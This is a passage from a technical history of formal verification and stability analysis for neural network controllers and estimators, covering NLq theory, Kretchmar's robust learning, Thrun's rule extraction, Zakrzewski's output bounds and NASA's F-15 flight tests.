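where a semicolon separates the rows. Each is stable alone, since applying either one twice sends every state to zero. But A₂ takes the state (1, 0) to (0, 2), and A₁ takes (0, 2) to (4, 0). The product A₁A₂ has an eigenvalue of 4, and a loop that alternates between the two matrices grows fourfold every two steps. A common P would require V(4, 0) < V(0, 2) < V(1, 0), which is impossible because V(4, 0) is 16 times V(1, 0). Mixing the matrices also causes trouble. Their average, [0 1; 1 0], swaps the two coordinates forever and never brings the state closer to zero.

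Finding P is a linear matrix inequality problem, which computers can solve efficiently, so a program can take a trained network's weights and produce a proof of stability. This is an automated check in the modern sense, sound but incomplete. When the search fails, the real loop may still be stable, because the enclosure allows sequences of matrices that the network would never produce. The number of matrices can also grow quickly, since n hidden nodes, each with its own γ, give up to 2ⁿ combinations of extreme values. Linear differential inclusions are still used to analyze the stability of neural loops, as Everett notes, alongside methods in which a solver checks a proposed Lyapunov function.

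In *NLq Theory*, Suykens, Vandewalle and De Moor (1996) developed a more general framework in which both the plant model and the controller can be networks. An NLq system has q linear layers alternating with nonlinear ones, and each nonlinear function lies between two straight lines, as tanh does. With one layer and no outside input, the system is x′ = ΓVx, where V is now a weight matrix and Γ is a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1.

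*NLq theory*, a later paper on recurrent networks by Suykens, Vandewalle and De Moor (1997), lists three types of sufficient conditions for stability, one of which uses diagonal scaling. In the one-layer case, this condition requires a positive diagonal matrix D such that DVD⁻¹ shrinks every vector. The multipliers in Γ cannot undo the shrinking, so the state goes to zero. For V = [0 2; 0.1 0], the unscaled test fails because V doubles the length of (0, 1). Measuring the second coordinate in units a quarter as large turns the matrix into [0 0.5; 0.4 0], which at least halves the length of every vector.

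The same group tested the theory on a physical system, a ball rolling on a tilting beam. In *NLq neural control theory*, Verreist, Van Acker and colleagues (1997) trained a controller under NLq stability conditions and ran it on the real ball and beam. Although this was an early stability method for neural networks, the controller was linear, and the network was a model of the plant.

### Learning inside a region of stable weights

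Reinforcement learning needs a stability guarantee that also holds while the controller is learning. Kretchmar remarked that without one, a controller might crash thousands of helicopters before learning to fly one.

Kretchmar distinguished static stability, which applies while a network's weights are fixed, from dynamic stability, which applies while they are changing. Checking static stability after every update does not guarantee dynamic stability. For example, the matrices A₁ and A₂ could come from the same loop before and after an update. Each would pass a static test, but a learning rule that switched back and forth between them would make the loop unstable. Kretchmar criticised the NLq training method because it established stability only for each set of weights separately.

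Kretchmar's solution used robust control, which designs controllers for a whole range of possible plants. The network adds a correction to the command of a conventional controller, and for the analysis Kretchmar rewrote each tanh node's multiplier as

γ = ½ + ½δ, with δ between −1 and 1.

The analysis treats δ as unknown. It puts everything known and linear in one block and the unknowns in another, and connects the two in a feedback loop. By the small gain theorem, the loop is stable if the product of the two blocks' largest amplifications is below 1, because a signal then shrinks each time it goes around the loop. Kretchmar used μ-analysis and integral quadratic constraints, two refinements that give less conservative results.

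To account for weight changes during learning, Kretchmar allowed each weight w to vary between w(1 − b) and w(1 + b) and used the analysis to find values of b for which the loop stays stable. These ranges form a box around the current weights. The learning algorithm can change the weights freely inside the box, and when a weight reaches the edge, learning pauses while the software computes a new box. *Control system and technique employing reinforcement learning having stability and learning phases*, a patent by Young, Anderson and colleagues, covers this alternation between learning and computing a new box. The analysis with integral quadratic constraints also limits how fast the weights may change, according to *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Static and Dynamic Stability*, a set of slides on the project by Anderson, Young and colleagues.

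Kretchmar described this as the first method to guarantee stability during learning. That claim is too broad, because Lewis and colleagues had already proved that errors stay bounded while a network learns. Their proof depended on a particular update rule, though, while Kretchmar's left the choice of learning algorithm largely open. Kretchmar's proof required a linear model of the plant with limited uncertainty, whereas Lewis and colleagues had allowed an unknown nonlinear function. Kretchmar, Young and colleagues published the method in a control journal as *Robust reinforcement learning control with static and dynamic stability* (2001).

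The evidence that learning improved control came from simulations. For a distillation column that behaved differently from its model, Anderson and colleagues reported a summed squared error of 0.646 with a conventional controller and 0.286 with a robust one. Learning within the stable boxes reduced the error to 0.243, 15% below the robust controller's. Learning without the boxes eventually performed as well, but the system was unstable at times during learning.

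The commercial μ-analysis program also did not match the theorem. Kretchmar acknowledged that it assumed unknowns that were linear and did not change over time, which is not true of a learning network. One could construct an unstable system that passed its test. Kretchmar still used the program as an indicator of stability, but relied for the guarantee on a slower program for integral quadratic constraints, which was then an unsupported test version from MIT. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems* (Zenati, 2026) still builds on integral quadratic constraints.

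### NASA's surrogate and the model Boeing 747

Wen, Callahan and Napolitano (1997), working at a software verification laboratory that NASA ran with West Virginia University, started with a controller that somebody else had already trained. They complained in *Verifying Stability of Dynamic Soft-computing Systems* that the known stability results depended on the details of each design and were hard to use in validation. Many practitioners relied on trial and error. A prominent researcher in fuzzy control had suggested in 1993 that building prototypes for certification might be all anyone could do. Wen and colleagues thought this inadequate for aerospace, where a continuous system has too many states to test exhaustively.

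They proposed to analyse a simpler stand-in for the network. Their surrogate was an adaptive network-based fuzzy inference system (ANFIS), which combines a few linear rules. Each rule applies fully in one part of the input space and fades out towards the next. With two rules f₁ and f₂ of strengths w₁ and w₂, the output is

g = (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂) / (w₁ + w₂).

ANFIS learns the rules, and the region where each rule applies, from examples generated by the trained network. A second ANFIS then learns the combined behaviour of the controller and plant. The engineer applies a stability method, such as Tanaka's, to each region and to the borders between regions.

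Wen and colleagues tried this on a network that balanced a pole on a cart. With the angle θ divided into overlapping ranges A₁ and A₂, and the angular velocity ω into B₁ and B₂, ANFIS extracted four rules:

| Angle | Angular velocity | Force on the cart |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | B₁ | 0.05θ + 0.165ω − 10.1 |
| A₁ | B₂ | 0.008θ + 0.012ω − 1.1 |
| A₂ | B₁ | 0.008θ + 0.012ω + 1.1 |
| A₂ | B₂ | 0.05θ + 0.165ω + 10.1 |

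The rules are much easier to read than a list of weights. The controller pushes hard in two of the combinations and gently in the others. But no single rule gives zero force when the pole is upright and still. The forces cancel there only through blending, for example when all four rules have equal strength. The stability of the upright position therefore depends mostly on how the strengths change near it, which the separate rules do not describe.

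For this example, Wen and colleagues' evidence was a phase diagram, a plot of paths through the possible angles and velocities. They computed it from the second ANFIS, and the paths led to the upright position. They did not apply Tanaka's test or any other algebraic method. The diagram covers only the paths drawn, and these were paths of the surrogate.

Applying the result to the real network requires a bound on the difference between the network and the ANFIS fitted to it. Wen and colleagues argued that an ANFIS can approximate any trained network as closely as desired, but this does not limit the error of the one they fitted. They also reported that a poor choice of the number of regions produced misleading rules, and that the only way to find a good number was trial and error.

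Suppose the surrogate for the cart's controller is u = −x/2, and the real network's command differs from it by at most δ. The difference acts like the gusts in the earlier example, and the cart approaches a band extending 2δ on either side of the mark. Without a value for δ, the surrogate can't be used to predict where the cart will go.

Even a small δ does not guarantee that the mark is a stable point. Suppose that within a millimetre of the mark the real network outputs u = x. The two commands differ there by at most 1.5 millimetres, yet the cart's distance from the mark doubles at each step until it leaves that zone. A proof that the cart settles on the mark also requires the difference to stay below c|x|, where |x| is the distance from the mark and c is less than one half. In the procedure of Wen and colleagues, the second ANFIS introduces a further error that would need its own bound.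 Tanaka's and Kretchmar's methods avoid this problem because their enclosures contain the real network by construction.

Wen and colleagues intended the method for AIRNET, a project to build a neural autopilot that engineers could verify. Its testbed was a 1:10 scale model of a Boeing 747 with networks distributed over seven microprocessors. Some networks would estimate the aircraft's aerodynamic state from its sensors, and others would hold altitude and speed or control a climb. The team planned to train one version of the sensing networks on a mathematical model of the aircraft and another on flight data, extract rules from both, and correct the mathematical model where the rules disagreed. They would fix the autopilot's weights after training and then check its stability through ANFIS.

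In June 1997 the researchers were still flying the model aircraft by radio control to collect training data, and had applied the stability tool only to the cart and pole. ANFIS could produce only one output, so the autopilot would need a separate surrogate for each command.

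## Guaranteed output bounds for trained networks, 1993 to 2004

Wen and colleagues could not tell how far the rules they extracted differed from the network. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995) had already shown how to extract rules and prove that the network obeys them. Thrun had been developing the technique, validity interval analysis, since 1993.

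Most earlier methods turned each node of a network into a rule and read the incoming weights as the rule's conditions. This works if each node has few connections and is always either on or off. But in an ordinary trained network, a single hidden node rarely stands for anything a person could name, so Thrun analysed the network as a whole. His rules are input-output properties of the form "if the input lies in this box, the class is C", where a box sets a lower and an upper limit on each input.

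### Proof by narrowing intervals

The analysis proves a rule by contradiction, starting from the assumption that some input in the box breaks it. It gives every node an interval that must contain the node's value, including an interval for the wrong output. Two alternating phases then narrow these intervals. The forward phase computes the smallest and largest value each node can take, given the intervals in the previous layer. The backward phase computes which values in the earlier layer are compatible with the intervals in the later one.

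Within one layer of weights, both phases use linear programming to find the minimum and maximum of a weighted sum under linear constraints. The activation function is not linear, but it always increases, so an interval for a node's output converts directly into an interval for the node's weighted input sum. If the constraints leave no possible value for some node, no input breaks the rule.

A network with two hidden nodes is enough to show the steps. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and let

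h₁ = σ(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = σ(x₂ − x₁), y = σ(h₁ + h₂ − 1.2),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. The rule to prove is that y is always below 0.5. Its opposite, y ≥ 0.5, would require h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1.2.

1. Forward: x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0.269 and 0.731. Their sum could be as high as 1.462, so there is no contradiction yet.
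2. Backward from the output: h₂ is at most 0.731, so h₁ must be at least 1.2 − 0.731 = 0.469. The same holds for h₂.
3. Backward to the inputs: h₁ ≥ 0.469 requires x₁ − x₂ ≥ −0.125, and h₂ ≥ 0.469 requires x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.125.
4. Forward again: with both conditions in force, neither hidden node can exceed 0.531. Their sum is at most 1.062, which contradicts the assumption and proves the rule.

Simple interval arithmetic would have stopped after the first step. In fact, h₁ + h₂ always equals 1, so y is always 0.45. If the constant in the output node were 1.01 instead of 1.2, the rule would still be true, but each round would lower the limit on the hidden nodes by only 0.01, and the proof would take 23 rounds. Each round requires solving several linear programs, and Thrun listed speed among the method's limitations.

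The method is sound but incomplete. It treats the layers of weights separately and passes only intervals between them, so it can lose dependencies between nodes and fail to prove a true rule. Thrun considered optimising over several layers at once, which would prove more rules, but warned that efficient nonlinear methods might produce rules that are false for the network.

The analysis can only check a rule it is given, so Thrun described two ways to search for rules. One starts from a single example, which is a box of zero size, and enlarges the box a little at a time for as long as the proof succeeds. The other starts with a general claim such as "every input is in class C". Whenever the proof fails, it splits the box and tries again on the pieces, as many later verification tools also do.

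### Safe positions for a robot arm

Thrun's main test was a small network that modelled a Mitsubishi robot arm mounted on a table. From 8,192 examples, the network had learned to compute the position of the arm's tip from the angles of its five joints. Some combinations of angles would put the tip below the table's surface, and Thrun wanted rules that separated these from the safe ones. Starting from joint angles of 30, 80, 20, 60 and −20 degrees, the analysis arrived at the rule

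if α₂ ≤ 90.5° and α₃ ≤ 27.3°, then the position is safe.

One rule, with eight of the ten limits on the angles removed, covered 17.1% of all possible configurations. Rules that started close to the table were much narrower. The first 10 rules together covered 30.2% of the configurations, the first 100 covered 47.8%, and 10,000 covered 84.4%. Thrun wrote that 11 rules were enough on average to cover more than half, which does not fit these figures. The border between safe and unsafe positions is curved, so no finite number of boxes can fill either region completely.

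The requirement was domain-specific, as in the usual account, but the network modelled the arm and did not control it. The proofs also apply only to the model. If the network's estimate of the tip's height is a centimetre too high near the table, a rule that is correct for the network can still allow the arm to hit the table.

Thrun also extracted compact rules from published networks for the MONK's problems, a set of benchmark classification tasks. Hernández-Espinosa, Fernández-Redondo and Ortiz-Gómez (2003) later used interval arithmetic to work backwards from a chosen output to boxes of inputs. In one case a single box accounted for 86% of the network's output, and in others 64 boxes accounted for all of it.

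Such results depend heavily on the network. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) considers whether a set of rules is free of contradictions and whether it covers every input. For ReLU networks, both questions are at least as hard as checking a single rule. They are co-NP-hard if the rules may use general linear inequalities, so probably no method is fast in every case.

### The comparison with a look-up table

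Certifiers needed a way to decide whether a product containing a network was safe. Lloyd's Register, which has certified ships and other equipment since 1760, commissioned Aston University in Birmingham to study the problem. Paven (1996), in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, reported that no established method existed. The project produced rules of good practice for data collection, design, training and testing, and turned them into guidelines for assessors. One of its two case studies was a system for detecting sleep disorders. Assessors could use the guidelines to show that developers had worked carefully, but not to prove anything about a network's outputs.

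Paven left neural controllers out because their training and validation raised too many difficult issues for the time available. He also observed that networks in use more often served as a model of the plant inside a conventional controller than as the controller. If that was typical, a method for verifying the networks then in use would have been applied mostly to plant models.

Zakrzewski, who worked on aircraft fuel systems in Vermont, described a way to verify trained networks in *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, a patent filed in December 1999 and granted in 2002. Software for fuel systems traditionally stored a function's values at the points of a grid, in a look-up table, and interpolated between them. For example, a table might give the amount of fuel in a tank from three numbers that describe the plane of the fuel's surface.

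Tables become unwieldy as inputs are added. A table with five inputs and 20 values for each needs 3.2 million entries, while a network with five inputs and 20 hidden nodes has only 141 weights and biases. Engineers later compressed an aircraft collision avoidance table into networks for the same reason.

Zakrzewski thought networks had a reputation for unpredictability because people confused training with operation. Training may be hard to predict, and two runs can end with different weights. But once the weights are fixed, the same input always gives the same output. The network then does simple arithmetic on stored numbers, as a lookup table does. Zakrzewski concluded that a network should be no harder to certify than a table, and that nobody needs to examine how it was trained. He limited this argument to pre-trained networks without internal memory.

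He acknowledged one important difference, which is that a network's largest possible output is harder to find than a table's. A table's interpolated value never goes outside the range of the entries around it, so an engineer can find the largest output by reading through the entries. An engineer cannot find a network's largest output by reading its weights, and the output can rise between two tested points, like the spike in the cart's controller in the first section. To be as easy to certify as a table, a network therefore needs a bound on its output between test points as well as determinism, and most of the patent is about how to calculate that bound.

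### From test points to a guarantee

The method divides the box of permitted inputs into small rectangular cells and evaluates the network at every corner. It also needs a Lipschitz constant K, which Zakrzewski calculated from the weights. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, one of his formulas is

K = s · Σₖ |vₖ| ‖wₖ‖,

where wₖ is the list of weights into hidden node k, ‖wₖ‖ is its length, vₖ is the weight from that node to the output, and s is the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1 for tanh and ¼ for the logistic function. The formula treats all the nodes as if they were at their steepest and pushed the output in the same direction. It can therefore be far too high. The function tanh(5x) − tanh(5x) is zero everywhere, but the formula gives K = 10. Zakrzewski gave other formulas too, and advised using the smallest result. He also suggested recalculating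 K for each cell, because most nodes are not at their steepest in any one cell.

At any point x in a cell, f(x) can differ from the value at a corner by at most K times the distance to that corner. Averaging these limits over all the corners gives

ȳ − KD ≤ f(x) ≤ ȳ + KD,

where ȳ is the mean of the corner values and D is the largest mean distance that any point in the cell can have from the corners. With a single input, the cell is an interval and the mean distance to its two ends is always half its width.

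Suppose f(0) = 0.2, f(0.1) = 0.3 and K = 4. Then ȳ = 0.25, D = 0.05 and KD = 0.2, so the output stays between 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05 and 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45 throughout the cell. The steepest permitted lines from the two ends meet at the upper bound, at x = 0.0625. If a further test at the midpoint gives 0.25, repeating the calculation on each half narrows the bounds to 0.125 and 0.375. The program does this for every cell, and the lowest and highest of all the bounds hold for the whole box.

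Additional inputs widen the margin even if K and the cell width stay the same, because the corners are further apart. In this example the margin is 0.2 with one input, 0.34 with two and 0.61 with five.

The method is sound if the arithmetic is exact. Zakrzewski assumed this and called numerical accuracy a technical detail. The method is also close to complete, since a finer grid can make the margin arbitrarily small. Given enough time, it can determine whether the output stays within any given limit, unless the output's extreme value exactly equals that limit.

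The patent gives the procedure as flow charts for a programmer, and its claims describe running the steps on a digital computer. Leofante and colleagues were therefore wrong to call the method merely analytical. Thrun's analysis was also a computer procedure, so automated verification began well before 2010.

### Comparing the network with the table

Bounds on the output can rule out absurd fuel readings, but they do not show that a reading is accurate. To show accuracy, Zakrzewski bounded the error e(x) = f(x) − φ(x), where φ is the table that the network replaces. The method above gives error bounds that are too loose to be useful. In the example, suppose the table holds 0.198 at x = 0 and 0.296 at x = 0.1. The errors at the two ends are only 0.002 and 0.004. But the network's slope may be as high as 4 and the table's is 0.98, so using only these slopes gives a margin of about 0.25 on either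 side.

A network that fits the table well has nearly the same slope as the table at the corners. Zakrzewski took advantage of this by also computing the gradient of the error at each corner, and a second constant, K′, which limits how fast the network's gradient can change. For one input, where the table is a straight line within the cell, the bounds are

ē + G_min · Δ/2 − K′Δ²/4 ≤ e(x) ≤ ē + G_max · Δ/2 + K′Δ²/4,

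where ē is the mean error at the two ends, Δ is the width of the cell, and G_min and G_max are the smallest and largest slopes of the error, measured from each end into the cell. With K′ = 2 and slopes of −0.04 and 0.06, the error lies between −0.004 and 0.011. Halving the width of the cell divides the last term by four. With more inputs, the table's own gradient also changes within a cell, and the formula has an extra term for that.

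According to the patent, the network is verified if these bounds can be determined. Taken literally, this criterion is too weak, because the procedure always produces bounds of some size. Verification also requires the error bounds to be within the tolerance that the aircraft needs, and Zakrzewski does say elsewhere that the error has to stay in a sufficiently small range around zero.

In *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*, Zakrzewski (2001) presented the method for networks that replace large tables. He explained that certification must rule out undesirable behaviour caused by overtraining, where a network fits its training examples closely but behaves badly between them. The training error does not reveal such behaviour, but the bounds also cover inputs between the examples.

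### Fuel sensors and measurement noise

In the patent's second application, the network estimates the mass of fuel directly from noisy sensors, which may measure pressure, temperature, acceleration and the travel time of an ultrasonic pulse. This is harder than replacing a table because the readings are correlated, so the combinations that can occur do not fill the box formed by the sensors' individual ranges. There is also no table that gives the correct fuel mass for a noisy set of readings.

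Zakrzewski solved both problems by putting the grid on the physical state of the tank instead of the sensor readings. The state might consist of two attitude angles, the height and temperature of the fuel, and the size of the acceleration. These can vary independently, so they do fill a box. For each state x, a simulation gives both the sensor readings ψ(x) and the true amount of fuel φ(x). If ζ is the measurement noise, the network's error satisfies

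|f(ψ(x) + ζ) − φ(x)| ≤ |f(ψ(x)) − φ(x)| + K‖ζ‖.

The grid method bounds the first term on the right. The second term allows for the worst possible noise. With K = 4 and noise no larger than 0.01, it adds 0.04 to the error bound, and a finer grid does not reduce that amount.

The guarantee also holds only if the simulation is accurate. Zakrzewski noted that certifying the network might require certifying the simulation and the sensors as well. Alternatively, an engineer can raise the assumed noise to cover the difference between the simulated and real readings, but this loosens the bound. Zakrzewski (2002) presented this version in *Verification of performance of a neural network estimator*, with commercial aircraft in mind.

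The proof covers a network combined with a model of a physical system, but the network only estimates the amount of fuel in the tank and does not affect it, so there is no closed loop. The patent does not deal with stability.

*Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications* (Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski, 2002) extended the use of Lipschitz constants to polynomial neural networks, whose nodes compute polynomials instead of functions such as tanh. These networks were meant to replace look-up tables in safety-critical control applications. A nonlinear polynomial has no single Lipschitz constant for all inputs. The slope of x², for instance, reaches 2 on the interval from 0 to 1 but 20 on the interval from 0 to 10. Bounds for such a network therefore depend on the limits placed on its inputs.

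Hull and colleagues reported that a software tool based on these methods was "in the process of being qualified by the FAA", the US aviation regulator, to verify networks in flight control. The tool checked the outputs of fixed networks that replaced tables, so it did not address the learning controllers that had concerned Jorgensen.

### Random samples in place of a grid

The main weakness of the grid is that the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 100 points per input, a network with five inputs needs 100⁵ = 10¹⁰ evaluations. Zakrzewski (2004), in *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, assumed a computer that could do 20 million a second. At that speed, five inputs would take about eight minutes, seven would take two months, and eight would take about 16 years. Even with 21 points per input, he calculated just under 10 days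 for 10 inputs and more than 400 billion years for 20. The grid was practical for his fuel gauging problems, which typically needed between one and ten million points. It would be impractical for a network that also reads delayed copies of its signals, because each delay adds an input.

His alternative was to test the network at random points. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen input breaks the required bounds. The chance of seeing no failure in M independent tests is (1 − p)ᴹ. If M is large enough that

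(1 − ε)ᴹ ≤ δ, or M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε),

then a network whose failure probability is ε or more would pass all M tests with a probability of at most δ. For small ε, M is about ln(1/δ)/ε. The number of inputs does not appear in the formula, although each evaluation takes longer for a larger network.

| ε and δ | Tests needed if none may fail | Tests needed under the general bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁷ | 6.9 × 10¹² |
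| 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ |

Chernoff's general bound applies however many tests fail. Zakrzewski needed far fewer tests because he rejected the network after a single failure. At one microsecond per test, his tests in the second row take less than six hours instead of more than 300,000 years. In the conference paper *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks*, Zakrzewski (2004) judged the method a viable alternative to the grid on the computers of the day.

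However, the result no longer covers every input. The spike in the cart's controller breaks the limit on about 0.3% of the interval, and 1,000 random tests would have about a 96% chance of finding it. If the spike were a million times narrower, even the 14 million tests in the first row would probably miss it. Missing it would be consistent with the result, which allows failures on up to a millionth of the inputs.

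δ is not the probability that the network is bad, either. To calculate that, one must assume how likely each value of p was before the tests. Zakrzewski showed that if all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely at the outset, the chance of failure on the next random input after M successful tests is 1/(M + 2). He regarded this starting assumption as conservative, since good training makes small values of p more likely.

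Failure limits for aircraft are usually set per hour of flight, typically at 10⁻⁹ for critical systems. A network that runs ten times a second runs 36,000 times an hour, so the permitted failure probability per run is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. (The patent application gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) With δ = 10⁻⁹, demonstrating such a low probability by testing would take more than 20 years at a microsecond per test.

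Zakrzewski pointed out that other software may filter out a single wrong output. If only three wrong outputs in a row could cause harm, and if failures were independent, a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per run would be enough. But failures are not independent, as he acknowledged. An input that has entered the region where the network fails is likely to still be in or near it a tenth of a second later.

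He expected regulators to resist a statistical argument because they had long required deterministic verification of software. He defended it by arguing that the simulation used to check the network only approximates the aircraft, with errors that engineers often describe statistically. Regulators also accepted statistical evidence about the reliability of hardware, and an occasional wrong output could count as sensor noise.

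The point about the simulation is reasonable, because even a complete proof leaves some uncertainty if the model is imperfect. The comparison with noise is less convincing. Random noise varies between readings, but a fixed network makes the same error whenever it receives the same input. If an aircraft cruises for an hour in a state where its network fails, averaging the readings will not help. The tests should therefore at least reflect how often the aircraft visits each state, as Zakrzewski recommended where such information exists.

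A network inside a control loop influences its own future inputs, so independent samples from a box may not represent the inputs it will receive. Zakrzewski proposed simulating the loop and treating each complete run as one sample. The tester then only has to decide whether the run succeeded. This would make it possible to test controllers when nobody knows the correct command at each moment, whereas the grid method needs a reference value at every point.

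Zakrzewski thought the same approach could work for recurrent networks, which feed earlier results back into themselves. Their output can depend on an endless series of past inputs, so covering the inputs with a grid is practically impossible. *Verifying Properties of Neural Networks* (2001) had explored formal methods for recurrent networks, but as part of a theory of what they can compute. He warned that testing recurrent networks by simulation might also be infeasible, because the method needs millions of samples and each could be a long run.

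## NASA's F-15 flight tests and the certification problem, 1997 onwards

While Zakrzewski worked on fuel gauges, which had no influence on how an aircraft flew, NASA was preparing to put neural networks into the control loop of a piloted fighter. Its Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) was meant to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. The project followed much the same two phases that Urnes had proposed in 1994. It first used a network that supplied a conventional controller with a description of the aircraft, then one that issued corrections itself.

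The test aircraft was a heavily modified F-15 with four redundant flight control computers and extra control surfaces, called canards, ahead of the wings. NASA's Dryden centre needed a way to evaluate the neural controller before flying it. In *Knowledge-Based Aircraft Automation*, a study that Dryden supported, Broderick (1997) extended NASA's standard software procedures to neural networks for this purpose.

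### A network that described the aircraft

The first network was pre-trained and supplied stability and control derivatives. These numbers describe how the forces and turning moments on an aircraft change with its attitude and the positions of its control surfaces. One of them gives the change in nose-up moment per degree of angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The network only modelled the aircraft, and a separate, conventional controller used the derivatives to recalculate its feedback gains ten times a second.

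A one-variable example shows why errors in the derivatives matter. Let the plant be dx/dt = ax + u, and let the controller minimise the total of x² + u² over time. If it works with an estimate â, its command is u = −kx, where

k = â + √(â² + 1).

With a = 1 and a correct estimate, k is 2.41 and the loop follows dx/dt = −1.41x. An estimate of 0.5 gives k = 1.62, and deviations shrink less than half as fast. Any negative estimate gives a k below 1, and deviations grow. A bound on the network's error can therefore support a claim about how the loop behaves, if engineers know how much error the loop tolerates.

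Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002), in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, reproduce a sample specification for this network. The network consisted of small sub-networks with tanh nodes, each of which took three to five of eight inputs (speed, altitude, two airflow angles and four control surface positions). The largest error in any derivative had to stay within 15% and the average error below 5%.

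*An Examination of Aircraft Aerodynamic Estimation Using Neural Networks* had found that the necessary accuracy ranged from ±3.77% to ±50%, depending on the derivative. If both sources measured error the same way, a uniform 15% limit was too loose for the most sensitive derivatives. The specification partly made up for this by also requiring engineers to double and halve three main derivatives and check that the aircraft still handled acceptably.

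### The 1999 flights and the wrong nozzles

*Flight Test of an Intelligent Flight-Control System* (Davidson, Bosworth and colleagues, 2003) describes the first flights, which ended in April 1999. At first the network received flight data and instruments recorded its outputs, but the controller did not use them. The team then connected the network to the controller, and the pilot could switch quickly back to the conventional system. FlightGlobal reported 15 flights in four weeks, at speeds from Mach 0.6 to 1.2. The aircraft overshot somewhat in pitch, and some pilots found it "a bit sloppy".

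The reason, according to Williams in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*, is that the team had trained the network on aerodynamic data for square engine nozzles, but the aircraft had round ones. Nobody noticed the mismatch until after the 1999 flights. Davidson and colleagues nonetheless reported handling qualities of the best grade, whereas Williams called the pitch handling degraded.

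Comparing the network with its training data could not have revealed this mistake, because the data described a different configuration of the aircraft. Even a proof that the network matched its table at every point would only have shown that it reproduced the wrong values. This was a failure of validation, which checks that a product suits its purpose, rather than of verification, which checks that it meets its specification.

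### Checks on the trained network

Mackall and colleagues described how to check such a network before flight. Their report includes an appendix by Johann Schumann of NASA Ames, who noted that no standard methods existed for checking even pre-trained networks. Most of the process was ordinary software engineering, with reviews of contracts, requirements, design, code and documents. The checks specific to networks covered the training data, the outputs, the sensitivity to small changes and when training stopped.

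The report's rule of thumb is that a network with W weights and a permitted error e needs about W/e training examples, so an error of 1% needs 100 examples per weight. The smallest training sets for the F-15 had about 500 records, enough by this rule for only 5 weights at an error of 1%, or 25 at 5%. The examples also had to cover the whole range of flight conditions in which the network would operate.

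The network then had to pass tests on different data. In the sample that Mackall and colleagues print, the training table gives one derivative as 0.000371 at a sideslip of 2 degrees and 0.00093 at 5 degrees. The test set gives 0.00065 at 3.5 degrees, the average of the two. All but one of the other test values in that part of the table are also midpoints, and the exception lies at the end of the training range. These tests could catch a network whose output was wrong midway between its training points, but they used no new information about the aircraft and did not check the rest of each interval.

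Software around the network replaced any input outside the training range with the nearest permitted value, so a speed of Mach 1.8 became Mach 1.6. Engineers could also clip outputs to a permitted range. These limits need to be chosen carefully. Schumann pointed out, for example, that a minimum altitude of zero could be dangerous for an aircraft flying in Death Valley, which is below sea level.

Sensitivity analysis estimated how much the output changed when an input changed slightly, in order to find sudden jumps. Mackall and colleagues advised engineers to examine the whole boundary of the flight envelope, or a sufficient sample of it, and not just its corners and midpoints.

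Training can stop when the error falls below a threshold, after a fixed number of rounds or when progress stalls. Each criterion can mislead. A low average error may hide a region where the network fits badly, and rounding can reduce an error to zero. Single-precision arithmetic rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000, so if one of these is the target and the other is the network's output, the computed error is zero and training stops as if the fit were perfect.

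All these checks tested the network at sample points. Each sub-network had at most five inputs, and the software kept each input within set limits, so Zakrzewski's grid method could probably have bounded every output between those points as well.

### An online network that could not touch the controls

The complete first generation, Gen 1, added an online-learning network to correct the derivatives when damage changed the aircraft. During flight, a separate program estimated the derivatives from the aircraft's motion and compared them with those from the pre-trained network. It sent the differences to the online network, along with a flag marking which estimates were reliable enough to learn from.

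The online network was a dynamic cell structure. It stores a set of reference points, and for each input v it finds the point w that is nearest. Learning moves that point a fraction ε of the way towards the input,

w ← w + ε(v − w),

and moves its neighbours by smaller amounts or creates new points where necessary.

NASA had revived the project in 2001 and decided not to retrain the pre-trained network, so the nozzle error became a test of whether the online system could find and correct it. In the summer of 2003 the aircraft flew with the online network running, but the team recorded its corrections without passing them to the controller.

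Williams compared two automated 15-second manoeuvres. The program estimated nearly the same correction to the most important pitch derivative both times, 0.0025 and 0.0024, more than half the original value. Another correction was less consistent, at 0.0017 and 0.0030. When Williams added the corrections to a simulation, the predicted handling improved from the middle of three grades to the best. The flights showed that the system could detect the error, but the evidence that it would have improved control came from simulation.

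Pilots often move several control surfaces together, which makes the separate effect of each surface hard to estimate from flight data. If two surfaces always move by the same amount, the data show only the sum of their effects. The team therefore cut the number of derivatives estimated in flight from 26 to 13 and left the rest at their pre-trained values.

A safety monitor combined groups of derivatives into checksums and compared them with stored limits. It switched the system off after one large discrepancy or several smaller ones in a row. If the checksum was a plain sum, two errors in opposite directions could cancel and go unnoticed.

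### Rules from the online network

In *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks* (2004), Darrah, Taylor and Skias tried to make the online network's contents readable. For each reference point, their program collected the closest training inputs and recorded the smallest and largest value of every variable. One rule gave a range for each derivative when the speed was between Mach 0.739 and 0.774, the altitude was between 20,271 and 21,234 feet, and two airflow angles were within narrow ranges.

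An engineer could compare these ranges with the requirements. For instance, if a programmer had set the network's initial reference points to zero, a rule might include speeds or altitudes at which the aircraft would never fly. Darrah and colleagues suggested investigating such rules further, and they also hoped to check that the derivatives changed smoothly from one region to the next.

Unlike Thrun's rules, these rules came without proof that the network obeyed them. Each rule described a box, but the region closest to a reference point usually has slanted sides, so a box could include inputs that the network would assign to a different point. Suppose two reference points lie at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the inputs assigned to the first are (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). The box around those inputs stretches from 0 to 0.9 in both directions and includes (0.8, 0.8), which the network would assign to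 (1, 1).

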